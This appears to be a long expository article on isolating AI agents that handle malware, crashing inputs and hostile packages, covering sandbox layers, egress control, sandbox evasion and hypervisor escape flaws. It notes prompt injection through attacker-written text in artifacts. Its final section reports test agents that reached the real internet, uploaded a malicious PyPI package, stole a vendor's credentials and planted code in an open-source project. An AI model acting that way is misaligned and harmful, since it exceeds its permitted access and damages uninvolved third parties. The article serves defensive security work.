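# Isolating AI agents that must run malware, crashing inputs and other hostile files

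## Why these agents cannot simply refuse dangerous files

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a debugger, in a loop. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next one. Security teams now use these agents to examine hostile artifacts, which are files, programs, packages or inputs that may attack whatever opens or runs them. The agents work in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change or contact. If the sandbox blocked everything, the artifact would do nothing worth watching, so the sandbox's designers have to decide what to allow.

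CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advises ordinary computer users in *Holiday Scams and Malware Campaigns* (2018) to avoid opening attachments in unsolicited email. Kent State University, in *Malicious Attachments*, tells anyone who doubts a file to leave it closed and report the message to the university's trained analysts. This advice works because somebody else opens the file, and an agent doing an analyst's work has to open it.

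### The three jobs

Malware analysis means finding out what a suspicious program does. Zeltser's *Mastering 4 Stages of Malware Analysis* describes a pyramid of techniques. Automated tools scan the file first, and then the analyst reads its static properties, such as embedded text and header fields, without running it. In the next step, called detonation, the analyst deliberately infects an isolated laboratory machine and watches the files, settings, processes and network traffic. If the sample tries to contact an attacker's server that the laboratory cannot reach, the analyst can set up an imitation server and run the sample again. At the top of the pyramid, the analyst takes the code apart with a disassembler and a debugger.

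Microsoft's Project Ire agent does much of this alone. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, the agent identifies the file's type and structure, then reconstructs its control flow graph, a map of which pieces of code can run after which. It analyzes the important functions with decompilers and other tools and adds each finding to an evidence log. A validator checks the draft report against that log before the agent gives its verdict. Microsoft tested the agent on nearly 4,000 files that its other automated systems could not classify. About nine in ten of the files the agent flagged were malicious, but it caught only about a quarter of the malware.

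Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. The fuzzer runs unattended, and most of the labor is in the tasks around it, which Bazalii and Fleischer (2025), in *Orion*, gave to a set of agents at NVIDIA. The agents choose which functions to test, prepare example inputs called seeds, and write a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the chosen function. They compile the harness, correct it using the compiler's errors, and send it to run. Harness writing took 49 minutes, down from about two weeks of human work. A fuzzing input can do damage even if nobody designed it as an attack, because random bytes that corrupt a program's memory can have unexpected effects.

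The next step is crash triage, which involves reproducing a crash, finding its cause and judging whether an attacker could exploit it. In *Automatic, Expressive, and Scalable Fuzzing with Stitching* (2026), a triage agent reduces each crashing test case to the smallest version that still fails, works out the probable cause and estimates how much control an attacker would have. It then assigns a severity and checks its earlier reports for duplicates. A program may crash far from the mistake that caused the crash, because corrupted data can pass through much of the program before anything visibly breaks. *SoK* (2026), a review of how developers find and fix operating-system bugs, describes finding the cause as the hardest part of triage and the one that slows everything after it.

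### Why reading the file is not enough

Results from triage systems count against limiting an agent to reading the code and the crash log without running anything. *FuzzAgent* (2026) describes a system that was run on 20 software libraries and collected 1,098 raw crash reports, which automated triage reduced to 128 candidate bugs. Reproducing the crashes then showed that 20 of the candidates were false. In 12 of them the agent had missed a documented rule for using the library, and in eight it had drawn the wrong conclusion about the cause. The team reported 102 bugs, and the libraries' maintainers have fixed 90. In a separate comparison, the same team tested a rival system called PromeFuzz, in which a language model reasons over the crash trace and statically retrieved material. PromeFuzz kept 316 candidates, of which one was genuine. The team was grading a competitor, which may have biased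 the comparison, but the gap is very wide.

Some evaluators no longer accept an agent's account of a crash. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), a separate judge rebuilds the agent's test program and runs it on four fresh pairs of virtual machines. If none crashes in the way the agent described, the report fails. Running code also helps an agent reason about a crash. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues gave an agent a Linux kernel crash that depended on the exact timing of two threads and came without a reliable way to reproduce it. The agent guessed the cause and wrote a program to test the guess. It failed many times but finished the triage in several hours without manual effort.

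Inspecting a hostile file without running it is not safe either. The *GNU Debugger Security Policy* acknowledges that GDB, a widely used debugger, has known bugs in loading malformed programs, and that a malicious file could exploit them to run its own code before anyone starts the program. It advises using a sandbox for any untrusted program, even if the user only intends to inspect it. An agent that refused to run files and only inspected them would lose its best evidence and still face some of the risk.

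Analysts therefore follow a working rule about where to run the file. Portland State University tells its malware students never to analyze a sample on their own machine or any system they care about, and to keep the network off or heavily filtered.

### One crash file, from arrival to report

Suppose a stranger reports a bug in an open-source image library and attaches two files: a small image that crashes the library and a compiled copy of the test program they used. A triage service starts a fresh virtual machine, which has its own kernel (the core of an operating system). The service then copies both files into the machine and assigns the task to an agent.

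The agent runs the test program on the image, and the program crashes. By then, code that a stranger chose has run in the sandbox. The test program may do more than it appears to, or bytes in the image may have taken control of it through the reported bug. Either way, the artifact can attack the sandbox, for instance by exploiting a kernel flaw.

To see where the program failed, the agent loads it into a debugger, which has to parse the program's structure and debugging information. *The artifact can attack the debugger or parser* at this step, and a successful attack gives the attacker the debugger's privileges. If the debugger runs as an administrator, the attacker gains administrator privileges even if the service carefully confined the test program.

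*The artifact's text can mislead the agent.* The model reads the function names and error messages that the debugger prints, as well as the comment stored in the image, which another tool prints. The stranger wrote some of this text. Text in data that an AI model wrongly treats as instructions is called prompt injection. A planted comment might persuade the agent to close the report as a duplicate or to run a command unrelated to the crash. This can happen without any software malfunctioning in the usual sense, and a stronger sandbox would not keep the text out.

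An agent may need to reliably reproduce a crash that happens only one time in ten. To do this, it might lift a memory limit, delete a directory that is in the way, or copy the files to a faster build server it can log in to. In each case the agent goes beyond its task with no help from an attacker. Bazalii and Fleischer list accidental file deletion among the ways agents damage their own working environments.

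The virtual machine has a network connection because the build had to download a package, so *harm can reach outsiders over the network*. Code from the attachments, or an agent that has lost track of its task, could use the connection to attack other people's machines from the service's own address. Network traffic that leaves a sandbox, directly or through a service the sandbox can reach, is called egress.

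Finally, the agent writes a report with the cause, a severity rating and a smaller image that still triggers the crash. That image is also hostile, and the maintainer who receives it may open it on an ordinary laptop. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* advises developers to review an agent's output before moving it out of the sandbox. This advice is mainly meant to prevent leaks of private data, but it applies equally well to images that cause crashes.

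### What each layer of isolation trusts

Every form of isolation has a trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. Stronger layers of isolation mostly expose less of that base to attack by a hostile file.

**Process restrictions** are the lightest layer. The operating system blocks a process from using certain files, network connections and system calls (requests to the kernel). The hostile code still makes system calls directly to the host's kernel, which also enforces the restrictions. The developers of gVisor, an open-source sandbox, describe such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise".

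A **container** is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but have a restricted view of the machine. Like a process-level tool, it depends on that kernel for isolation, and it also depends on whoever wrote its settings. The two can be ranked only loosely. In *Securely deploying AI agents*, Anthropic rates its own process-level tool as good because of its secure defaults, and rates containers as dependent on their setup.

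A **user-space kernel**, such as gVisor, is a program that handles a sandboxed program's system calls itself, so few reach the host's kernel. An attacker has to break the user-space kernel and then the host's kernel, which share no code. Anthropic says this adds almost no overhead to pure computation but makes work that constantly opens and closes files 10 to 200 times slower.

A **virtual machine** has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. A microVM is a stripped-down version that starts quickly. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel does not automatically control the host, because the isolation depends on the hypervisor, the processor and the code that imitates hardware devices. Anthropic cautions that a virtual machine is not automatically safer than a user-space kernel, since its safety depends heavily on the hypervisor and the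 device code. Some jobs clearly call for a virtual machine. For example, an agent that triages kernel crashes needs one because a container shares the host's kernel, so a kernel crash there would bring down the host.

A **separate physical machine** shares neither a processor nor a hypervisor with anything valuable. It therefore blocks attacks that read a neighbor's data through side effects in a shared processor, which neither gVisor nor a virtual machine prevents. Operators must still trust the machine's firmware, the network it is plugged into, and the people who wipe it between samples. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) reports that malware authors build in checks for analysis environments and suppress malicious behavior when they find one. A physical machine can help here too, because it has fewer of the signs that reveal such an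 environment.

### The host, the secrets and the outsiders

All five layers protect the host but do little for secrets placed inside the sandbox. In *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) compared 14 sandbox products for the security vendor Pillar. They point out that a microVM with cloud credentials inside is hardly safer than a container with the same credentials. The remedy is to keep the secrets elsewhere. Anthropic recommends a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that adds the password or key to each outgoing request, so that the agent can use a service without holding the credential. In crash triage this solves only part of the problem, because an unfixed vulnerability is itself a secret and the agent cannot work without seeing it.

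Protecting third parties also requires limits on outbound network traffic. A flawless microVM protects the host, but malware inside it can still attack other machines if it has an open internet connection. Allowing only listed destinations reduces the risk but doesn't remove it because, as Anthropic warns, an agent can send data to any destination on the list.

Investigators therefore need to distinguish an escape from an open path. In an escape, code inside a sandbox gains access that the sandbox was meant to deny. If the image in the invented case used a hypervisor flaw to read the host's disk, that was an escape, and the hypervisor needs repair. If the service's operators had connected the host's disk to the virtual machine for convenience, the image could have stolen the same data without a flaw. That is an open path, a misconfiguration that a stronger hypervisor would not have prevented.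 gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* makes a similar distinction, classing an outbound connection as a security flaw if the operator had switched networking off. Likewise, GDB's maintainers do not consider it a bug that a program under the debugger runs with the debugger's privileges.

### Where the agent sits

The operator also has to decide whether to run the agent inside the sandbox or run it elsewhere and have it use the sandbox as a tool. *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 2026) describes both options.

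An agent running inside the sandbox has its files and tools at hand, much like a developer on a laptop. But it usually has to reach a language model on a company's servers, so the sandbox that holds the hostile artifact also needs a network connection. The artifact may also be able to tamper with the agent's software or logs. OpenAI calls this arrangement convenient for prototypes and notes that it puts the control software and the commands it issues within one boundary. Anthropic's guide keeps the agent inside but moves the credentials and network rules out to a proxy.

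An agent outside the sandbox sends commands in and reads the output that comes back. The sandbox doesn't need internet access, and the artifact can't reach the keys, logs or human approvals. However, some of the output is text the attacker wrote. The maintainers of REMnux, a malware-analysis toolkit that accepts either placement, see a small chance that such output could influence an agent on the analyst's workstation, but they give no measurement. A misled agent would have whatever access the analyst gave it, on a machine the analyst cares about. An outside agent therefore needs tight limits of its own, ideally a single tool that sends commands into the sandbox and no command line on the workstation.

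## Malware farms: deciding which traffic a live sample may send

A botnet is a group of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely, usually through a command-and-control server. The program on each infected computer, known as a bot, may do nothing until it receives a command from that server, such as to send spam or attack a website. An analyst may therefore learn very little from running a bot without network access, but unrestricted access could let the bot carry out those commands.

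In *GQ*, Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011) described a "malware farm" they had operated for six years. It lets a bot talk to its controller but stops its attacks from leaving the farm. Other researchers often took less care. The developers of CWSandbox, an earlier analysis system, conceded that using it "might cause some harm to other machines connected to the network".

### How GQ controls each connection

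A gateway sits between the farm and the internet. The infected machines, which the researchers call inmates, are on one internal network, and the operators manage the equipment over another. Each inmate has its own VLAN, a virtual network segment that the switches keep separate. It can therefore reach another inmate only if the gateway connects the two. An inmate can be a virtual machine, an emulated computer or a small physical one.

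When an inmate opens a connection, the gateway diverts it to a separate machine, the containment server, with a short message giving the two endpoints and the inmate's VLAN number. The containment server applies that inmate's policy and returns one of six verdicts, some of which it can combine.

| Verdict | What happens to the connection |
|---|---|
| Forward | It goes out unchanged |
| Rate-limit | It goes out, but no faster than a set rate |
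| Drop | The gateway discards it |
| Redirect | It goes to a different destination |
| Reflect | It goes to a stand-in server inside the farm |
| Rewrite | The containment server relays it and changes the contents |

The gateway handles the rest of the connection by itself after every verdict except "rewrite". For a rewrite, the containment server stays between the two endpoints and can alter traffic in both directions. In one example from the paper, a bot requests a program file from a website. The containment server requests a different file and then returns a "file not found" error to the bot.

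GQ began as a trap for worms, which are programs that spread by themselves, and its first version had no containment server. The gateway's code contained a fixed nine-step policy, and the operators had to take the system down to change it. In the later design, the gateway rarely changes, and each policy is a small piece of Python code that blocks everything by default. The custom gateway code has about 5,000 lines, the containment server about 2,200 and the policies about 1,000. All of this code is part of the trusted computing base that protects outsiders, as are the switches and the gateway's operating system.

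A safety filter on the gateway caps the rate of connections, overall and to any one destination. Even if an operator writes a bad policy, the filter should limit a flood of traffic or a scan of many machines. It would not stop a single connection that exploits a vulnerable server.

A bot may need to send little traffic outside the farm. In one of GQ's activity reports, the gateway forwarded 682 connections from a spam bot called Grum to its controller. It reflected another 144,997, all attempts to send mail, to an imitation mail server inside the farm.

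### Starting from a closed network

To write a policy for a new sample, the operators first block all outside contact. They run the sample and redirect everything it sends to a sink server, which accepts any traffic and gives no meaningful reply. From the sink's records, they try to work out what each connection is for, and in particular which ones the sample uses to request instructions.

The operators then open the narrowest path they believe is safe. For example, they may allow only web requests whose addresses follow the same pattern as the bot's requests for instructions. Kreibich and colleagues warn against allowing web traffic in general, because the same bot may use it to attack websites. The operators run the sample again, study how it uses the new access and adjust the policy. They repeat this until only the control traffic gets out.

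The work is mostly manual, and the researchers admit that it can take a long time, but it also taught them a good deal about the malware. In 2008 they were studying Storm, a botnet in which some bots relay messages between the controllers and the other bots. Published articles often described these relay bots as harmless in themselves. The team let out only the control traffic and sent everything else to the sink, where file-transfer connections unexpectedly arrived. Someone higher up in the botnet was trying to use the relays to log in to websites with known passwords and plant malicious code in their pages. A policy based on the published descriptions would have let those attacks through.

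Encryption makes narrow rules harder to write because it hides the URL pattern of a web request. For Rustock, another spam bot, GQ's containment server filtered the unencrypted web traffic, but the gateway forwarded 287 encrypted connections unchanged.

### What got out of GQ

Kreibich and colleagues report no case in which a sample broke out of its virtual machine, but they describe one incident that looked like a containment failure. In June 2009 a public blacklist of spam sources listed the addresses of inmates running Waledac, another spam bot. The operators had allowed a single test email to a Gmail server, because Waledac stopped working when the farm's imitation mail server did not greet it as Google's would. The bots introduced themselves to mail servers with a recognizable word, which Google spotted and reported to the blacklist providers.

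This was an open path as defined here, because the operators had chosen to allow the message. They stopped allowing even test emails. Other spam bots also checked the greeting, so the team changed the imitation mail server. When a bot first tried to reach a new mail server, the imitation now fetched the real server's greeting and passed it on. This kept the bots running, but it also opened a small new channel to the outside.

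Choosing a policy by the malware's name is also risky. A sample the team ran in February 2010 behaved sometimes like one botnet's software and sometimes like another's. The researchers had no tool to test whether a policy worked as intended, which they call a deficiency. They relied on hourly and daily traffic reports and on checking blacklists for their own addresses. These checks can reveal a mistake only after traffic has left.

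### Why Botlab stopped

Botlab was a University of Washington system for studying spam botnets. Its operators blocked traffic to ports associated with known vulnerabilities and capped each sample's connection rate, data volume and running time. They eventually decided that these limits were not enough and stopped analyzing new samples. According to Kreibich and colleagues, the operators feared that even a harmless-looking control message could cause bots outside the laboratory to send harmful traffic. They allowed existing samples to contact only their current controllers and planned to cut each connection when the controller moved.

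They also imagined a botnet whose control messages were also attacks. Another bot would read such a message as an instruction, but the message might compromise any other computer that received it. An analyst who could not tell which machines belonged to the botnet could not safely let any message out.

Kreibich and colleagues were more optimistic. They found that most samples still used control traffic that an analyst could readily tell from an attack. They argued that if the two became impossible to separate, an operator could keep the network closed and accept that the malware would not run properly. This addresses disguised attacks, but not ordinary control messages that set off harm elsewhere. Alwabel, Shi and colleagues, in *Safe and Automated Live Malware Experimentation on Public Testbeds*, accept that nobody can guarantee safety once traffic leaves the testbed. Their example is a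 web request, which is harmless alone but part of an attack if thousands of machines send it to the same site at once.

### What a closed network costs

In *Understanding Malware's Network Behaviors using Fantasm*, Deng, Shi and Mirkovic tried to measure how much malware behavior goes unseen when analysts block all outside traffic. Their system, Fantasm, ran malware on physical machines in DeterLab, a shared research laboratory. They set the rule for each kind of connection by considering whether the malware needed it to continue, whether they could fake the reply, and how risky it would be to let the connection out.

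They dropped connections that the malware did not need. If they could fake the reply, they sent the connection to an impersonator, a stand-in server that gives generic answers. They let a connection out only if the malware needed it, they could not fake the reply, and they judged the risk low. They let out web traffic and the lookups that turn website names into network addresses. They sent email, file transfers and "ping" messages, which test whether a machine is reachable, to impersonators, and dropped nearly everything else. If a sample made too many connections that received no reply, a sign of scanning or flooding, they ended its run.

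The researchers downloaded their samples in March 2017 and selected 2,994, aiming for a balance of types such as worms, ransomware and bots. They ran each one for five minutes with all outside traffic blocked and for five minutes under the partial rules. Of the 2,994 samples, 1,737 produced some network activity, and 1,354 made more connections under the partial rules. Those 1,354 were 78% of the samples with network activity and 45% of all the samples.

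Deng and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that 78% of the active samples "will become dormant in full containment". A sample that made ten connections on a closed network and twelve on a partly open one would count toward the 78%, although it was never dormant. Some increase is also almost automatic, because a sample must look up a website's address before it can connect to the site. One successful lookup may therefore add a connection without revealing anything about the malware's purpose.

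Connection counts also don't measure what a sample does on the infected machine. It might encrypt every file without using the network, or make a hundred extra connections that all repeat the same failed request. Alwabel and colleagues, at the same institute, had proposed a more informative test. They compare the number and variety of system calls a sample makes with and without a connection, and check whether it stops running when they refuse the connection. This would show more of what the analyst loses by blocking the connection, but not whether the lost activity mattered.

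The five-minute limit probably hid some behavior under both sets of rules. Of the 66 worms that GQ caught in early 2006, three took longer than five minutes on average to infect the next machine. The samples also date from 2017, and the share of malware that depends on a live server may have changed since then. Fantasm's result is good evidence that closing the network changed the behavior of many samples, but the exact percentage is a poor guide to how much an analyst would miss today.

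As evidence of safety, Deng and colleagues report that they received no abuse complaints in twelve weeks and did not find their address on any of the 203 blacklists they checked. This is reassuring about spam and floods, which people tend to notice, but it is weaker evidence against quiet attacks on websites whose owners never find out. Fantasm let out the general web traffic that GQ's operators had warned against. A web server under attack would often reply, so the attack might not count toward the limit on unanswered connections.

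Full containment still suits some work, such as rehearsing a botnet takedown. Researchers can run a copy of the whole botnet in a closed laboratory with their own control server. However, they have to build that server first, and they will not learn which commands the real controller would have sent.

### One network setting for the whole run

CAPE, an open-source malware sandbox, is a current example of a simpler design. It descends from Cuckoo, which began in 2010. The operator prepares a Windows virtual machine and saves a snapshot of its state. For each sample, software on the host starts a clean machine, copies in the file and runs it. According to CAPE's documentation, the system records Windows function calls, file changes, network traffic and screenshots, and can save the machine's full memory. It also tries to extract the code and settings that malware keeps compressed or encrypted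 until it runs. Afterward the virtual machine returns to the snapshot.

Restoring the snapshot prevents one sample from affecting the next run, but it cannot undo the effects of traffic the sample has already sent. Cuckoo's *Per-Analysis Network Routing* lets the operator choose a network setting for each run. One setting blocks all outside traffic, another sends it to simulated internet services, and a third gives the sample full internet access through a connection the developers call the "dirty line". CAPE also lets the operator choose a route for each run, and a helper program with administrator rights applies it.

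These settings are much coarser than GQ's verdicts, because one choice covers every connection in the run. An operator who wants to allow a bot's control traffic but not its spam has to add a gateway with its own rules. The choice also affects how to read a report, because a sample that did nothing in a sandbox without internet access may only have been waiting for a server. VirusTotal's *In-house Sandboxes*, the file-scanning service's guide to its own systems, lists the network access available in each.

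CAPE now has a connector that lets AI agents operate the sandbox. According to the documentation, operators should hide dangerous functions, such as deleting analysis tasks, from the agent. They can also limit submissions to one folder so that the agent cannot upload sensitive files from the host. Operators should be just as careful with the network setting, because an agent that can choose the route for a run could give a live sample full internet access by mistake.

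An agent could do some of the slow work in GQ's method by reading the sink server's records and proposing which connections to allow. But the attacker wrote the traffic in those records and may have designed it to look harmless. A person should approve each proposed connection, and the agent should have no access to the gateway that enforces the rules.

### How malware recognizes a sandbox

Even with a suitable network, a sample may detect the sandbox and hide its behavior. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion*, which presents a system called ABLE, describes several kinds of check. Malware may look for missing hardware, such as a fan or temperature sensor, or for instructions that take longer than they would on an ordinary computer. It may also look for mouse and keyboard activity, or for user names that analysts are known to use. In the paper's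 tests of a public toolkit of 228 checks against four major sandboxes, 17 checks got past at least one sandbox, and an attacker needs only one that works.

Sandbox developers can remove the obvious clues. Deng and colleagues replaced DeterLab's standard computer and user names with ordinary ones. Differences between physical and emulated processors are harder to hide. Alwabel and colleagues ran 19,412 tests comparing the two, and nearly half exposed a difference. They worked out how to conceal each difference but had not yet built the changes into the emulator. GQ's operators avoided the problem by running some samples on physical machines.

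Containing a sample or speeding it up can also reveal the sandbox. The Waledac spam bot stopped because the mail server's greeting was wrong. Other spam bots broke the official email rules and never sent their messages, because GQ's imitation server enforced those rules too strictly. Some malware waits for hours before acting, so an analyst may speed up the machine's clock. MITRE's reference entry *Dynamic Analysis* notes that malware could detect the change as well.

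Alrawi and colleagues, in *SoK: An Essential Guide For Using Malware Sandboxes*, measured how much a sandbox's setup affects the activity it records. They reviewed 84 papers, drew up guidelines and ran 1,471 samples in two sandboxes. The one that followed the guidelines recorded between 1.6 and 11.3 times as much activity as the other. The guidelines cover choices such as how to monitor the sample and whether to add documents and browsing history so that the machine looks used. Some samples still failed to run or detected the analysis, and combining results from both sandboxes sometimes helped. An agent that sees nothing suspicious in one run should therefore report that result without calling the file safe.

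### Using AI to draw out hidden behavior

ABLE uses language models to get past the checks. When a sample quits early, a model reads the record of the last instructions it executed and looks for the decision that made it stop. The model then writes a rule that tells CAPE's debugger to skip or change that step. The system reruns the sample with the rule, and if the attempt fails, the model receives the debugger's log and tries again.

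The researchers chose 334 Windows samples that other tools had marked as evasive. They used four small language models with four prompt styles and allowed up to three attempts for each combination. An attempt succeeded if the rule took effect and CAPE recorded at least one type of behavior missing from the baseline run. Together, the combinations succeeded on 264 samples (79%), while the best single combination succeeded on 92 (27.5%).

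The 79% figure comes from giving each sample up to 48 attempts. Behavior varies somewhat between runs, so a few of the new observations may have been due to chance, although the researchers reduced this risk by choosing the most active of at least four baseline runs. The new behavior was not always important. The most common example, seen in 109 samples, was a query about the keyboard layout, which malware may use as another check on where it is running. The full experiment took about 765 hours on one machine, or roughly ten samples a day.

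The ABLE team ran everything, including the models, locally and without internet access. The system could remove a check that stopped the malware, but without a connection it could not supply instructions from a real controller. In one case it revealed a program's attempts to contact malicious addresses and recovered the addresses from the program's settings. An analyst would still have to decide whether to allow those connections.

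Other malware waits for a person to click on something. Ivanchenko, Karpinski and colleagues (2026), in *An Agent-Based Model of a Controlled Detonation System for Sandbox Analysis*, trained an AI operator to use the sandbox's screen as a person might. In an emulated setting with 180 samples, the operator triggered more activity, and sooner, than leaving the sample alone or following a fixed script. The team has not yet compared it with earlier systems or tested which parts of the design produced the gain. Neither 2026 project measured how much more the samples would have done with a partly open network, so Fantasm's older experiment remains more direct evidence on that question.

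### When malware can break out of the virtual machine

GQ's designers accepted that malware might take complete control of an inmate, including its kernel, but assumed that it "cannot break out of the virtual environment". Researchers and attackers have since shown that this assumption is generally unsafe, and one serious flaw became public while GQ was still running.

| Disclosed | Affected component | Possible effect | Fix |
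|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Virtual display in VMware products, including ESX | A program in the virtual machine could run code on the host | VMware patches |
| May 2015 | Virtual floppy-disk controller in QEMU, known as VENOM | A program in the virtual machine could run code in the QEMU process on the host | Patches from QEMU and the makers of products that use it |
| March 2025 | Communication interface in VMware ESXi and Workstation | An administrator in the virtual machine could run code in the host process that runs it | VMware updates |
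| March 2025 | VMware ESXi | Code in that host process could write to the host's kernel and escape the process's own sandbox | VMware updates |
| March 2025 | File-sharing feature in VMware ESXi, Workstation and Fusion | An administrator in the virtual machine could read memory from the host process | VMware updates |

GQ used both ESX and QEMU. Nothing in the published account suggests that any sample exploited the 2009 flaw there, and the QEMU flaw became public only after the account appeared. Broadcom, which now owns VMware, said in its March 2025 advisory that it had information suggesting attackers had already exploited all three of the newer flaws. Two of them require administrator rights inside the virtual machine, but that requirement offers little protection in a malware laboratory, where operators expect the sample to gain those rights.

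Most malware probably contains no hypervisor exploit, because such exploits are valuable and an attacker risks losing one by using it. A service that accepts files from strangers cannot rely on this, especially if attackers know what else is on its hosts. In GQ, an escaped sample would have reached a machine that held other inmates and was controlled over the management network. From there it might have been able to attack the gateway without passing through the containment server. Keeping the gateway on separate hardware helps only if the management network is also tightly restricted.

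Operators can reduce the risk by installing updates quickly and removing virtual devices they do not need. MicroVMs already leave out most of these devices. Switching a device off in the settings may not be enough, though. CrowdStrike, the security company that disclosed VENOM, warned that on Xen and QEMU the vulnerable floppy-disk code stayed active even after an administrator disabled the drive.

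Running one virtual machine inside another adds a barrier. The ABLE team ran its Windows machine inside a Linux virtual machine on VMware Workstation, so a sample would have had to break out of both to reach the physical host. The paper gives the Workstation version as 17.0. If that number is exact, the outer barrier lacked the fixes for the March 2025 flaws, which Broadcom released in version 17.6.3.

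If a sample runs on a physical machine instead, the operator has to clean the disk after each run. GQ's operators could reinstall Windows over the network in about six minutes, or restore it from a hidden section of the same disk in about ten. Restoring from the disk let them reset every machine at once. The network method is safer because it keeps the clean copy on a different computer, while malware with full control of the machine might be able to alter the hidden copy.

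## Scanners compromised by the files they were checking

Programmers publish packages of reusable code on public registries such as PyPI, the main one for Python, where anyone with a free account can upload. Security companies run scanners that fetch new uploads and check them for malware, ideally before many people have installed them. The operators of a malware farm expect every sample to be hostile, but most package uploads are harmless, so engineers may build a package scanner like any other internal service and give it passwords and keys for the company's other systems.

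### The test package that reached 15 scanners

In 2026 one of these scanners gave an AI agent a way into the scanner owner's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the case, one of several that year in which agents taking cybersecurity tests reached real systems. The agent, running on the model Claude Mythos 5, had to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

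In the fictional company's files, the agent found setup instructions for new developers that included installing a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The agent expected the company's machines to install anything published under that name. It created a malicious package, opened a PyPI account and uploaded the package to the real registry.

The package stayed up for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs Python packages to check them for malware. When it installed this one, the hidden code ran and sent the company's credentials to a collection point the agent had set up. The agent then used the credentials to reach more of the company's infrastructure. Anthropic added in a follow-up that September that this included a live database.

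The agent did not know this company existed when it uploaded the package. According to Anthropic, the organizations affected by its test incidents had not detected the activity. Anthropic found it in July while reviewing old test records and notified the organizations on July 27.

Anthropic's July report doesn't name the package or the company. The description fits many businesses, and several people asked StepSecurity whether it was the victim. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed in writing that StepSecurity was not.

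In its September follow-up, Anthropic said it believed all 15 systems belonged to security vendors that were deliberately installing new packages in sandboxes to assess them. If so, all 15 were meant for running suspicious code, and Anthropic reports stolen credentials from only one. The other 14 may have differed from it in several ways, which limits the comparison. Anthropic's count would also miss any scanner that blocked all egress if it includes only machines that contacted the agent's collection point.

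### Why installing the package ran it

Sharma explains that a Python package can run its author's code during installation, through a setup script, and again when another program imports it. Packages in other major registries work in much the same way. A scanner that installs a package before inspecting it has therefore already run any malicious code in its setup script.

Installing a prebuilt Python package mostly means copying files, but one of them may be a startup file that runs whenever anyone starts Python on that machine. In March 2026 attackers put malware into new releases of LiteLLM, an established library for calling language models. Willison (2026) reproduces part of the investigation by Callum McMahon, who reported the attack to PyPI. McMahon had Claude download a fresh copy inside an isolated Docker container. Claude inspected the package file and found a startup file that launched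 hidden code.

A package file is an archive, so a scanner can list its contents and catch some malware without running the setup script. It will miss code that the package downloads only after installation, which is one reason vendors install packages.

A scanner also can't safely exempt well-known packages. PyPI (2026) reports that most malware on its registry arrives as new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones. But attackers added malware to LiteLLM and telnyx, which people already used, and it collected credentials and files as soon as somebody installed either package.

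Anthropic's two explanations of the scanner's failure seem to conflict. In July Anthropic believed that the vendor's scanner treated PyPI packages as safe to install. By September it believed that all 15 vendors were installing packages in sandboxes because the packages might be unsafe. Both could be true if the vendor confined the package but left credentials in the sandbox, or if an earlier stage of its pipeline installed the package before the confined analysis began. In either case this was a misconfiguration, not an escape, because the code could already reach the credentials.

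### Keeping credentials out of the scanner

Without the credentials, the agent would have controlled a scanning machine only until the scan ended. The credentials let it log in to the company's other systems from its own machine, even after the scan had finished. Deleting the sandbox or removing the package from PyPI would not have ended that access. The company had to cancel the credentials, which it could not do until it knew they had been taken.

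The case supports a rule against standing credentials, meaning passwords or keys that remain available on a machine whether or not the current job needs them. According to Sharma, StepSecurity says it applies the rule by running each package in a new sandbox without production secrets, customer data or keys to the company's systems, while a monitor records the files, processes and network connections. StepSecurity sells that monitor, and Sharma cites no independent test of the setup. The rule is sound even without the product, because code cannot steal credentials that are not on the machine.

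Removing password files may not be enough, because many cloud providers let a virtual machine request temporary keys from a local service, and any code on the machine may be able to request them too. An operator also has to remove the machine's cloud permissions or block access to that service. Anthropic has not said what kind of credentials the scanner leaked.

The main drawback of running a scanner without credentials is that it cannot log in to private registries, where companies keep packages for their own use, so it cannot install those packages or anything that depends on them. GitHub accepts a similar limitation in Dependabot, a service that checks a project's packages for updates. For some programming languages, this check can run code supplied by the package, and GitHub's documentation warns that a compromised package could steal registry credentials this way. If a user gives Dependabot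 access to a private registry, it therefore stops running such code by default, which may cause some updates to fail.

An operator who needs both can use a separate machine to log in, download the package and pass it into the sandbox unopened. That machine must also fetch the package's dependencies, but it may not be able to identify them all, because some packages' dependencies are determined only when their setup script runs.

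For agents in general, Anthropic recommends a proxy that adds the login to each outgoing request. This is more convenient but protects less. The proxy keeps the login hidden from hostile code, but the code can still send its own requests through the proxy and read whatever the login allows. For a scanner, the login should at least be read-only and cover as few packages as possible.

Keeping credentials out of a sandbox can also limit the analysis. Malware that looks for them may do little if it finds none, so the analyst learns less about what it would have stolen. Operators can plant decoy keys that grant no access and raise an alarm if anyone tries them. A careful attacker might recognize a decoy, but the operator loses nothing if the malware takes it.

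### The student who used a container

In July 2026, another agent running on Mythos 5 got its code to run in a stranger's sandbox, but this time the code found nothing to steal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given the agent a cybersecurity challenge and open internet access. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, which it mistook for part of the challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), a member of the public became suspicious of the code and opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm.

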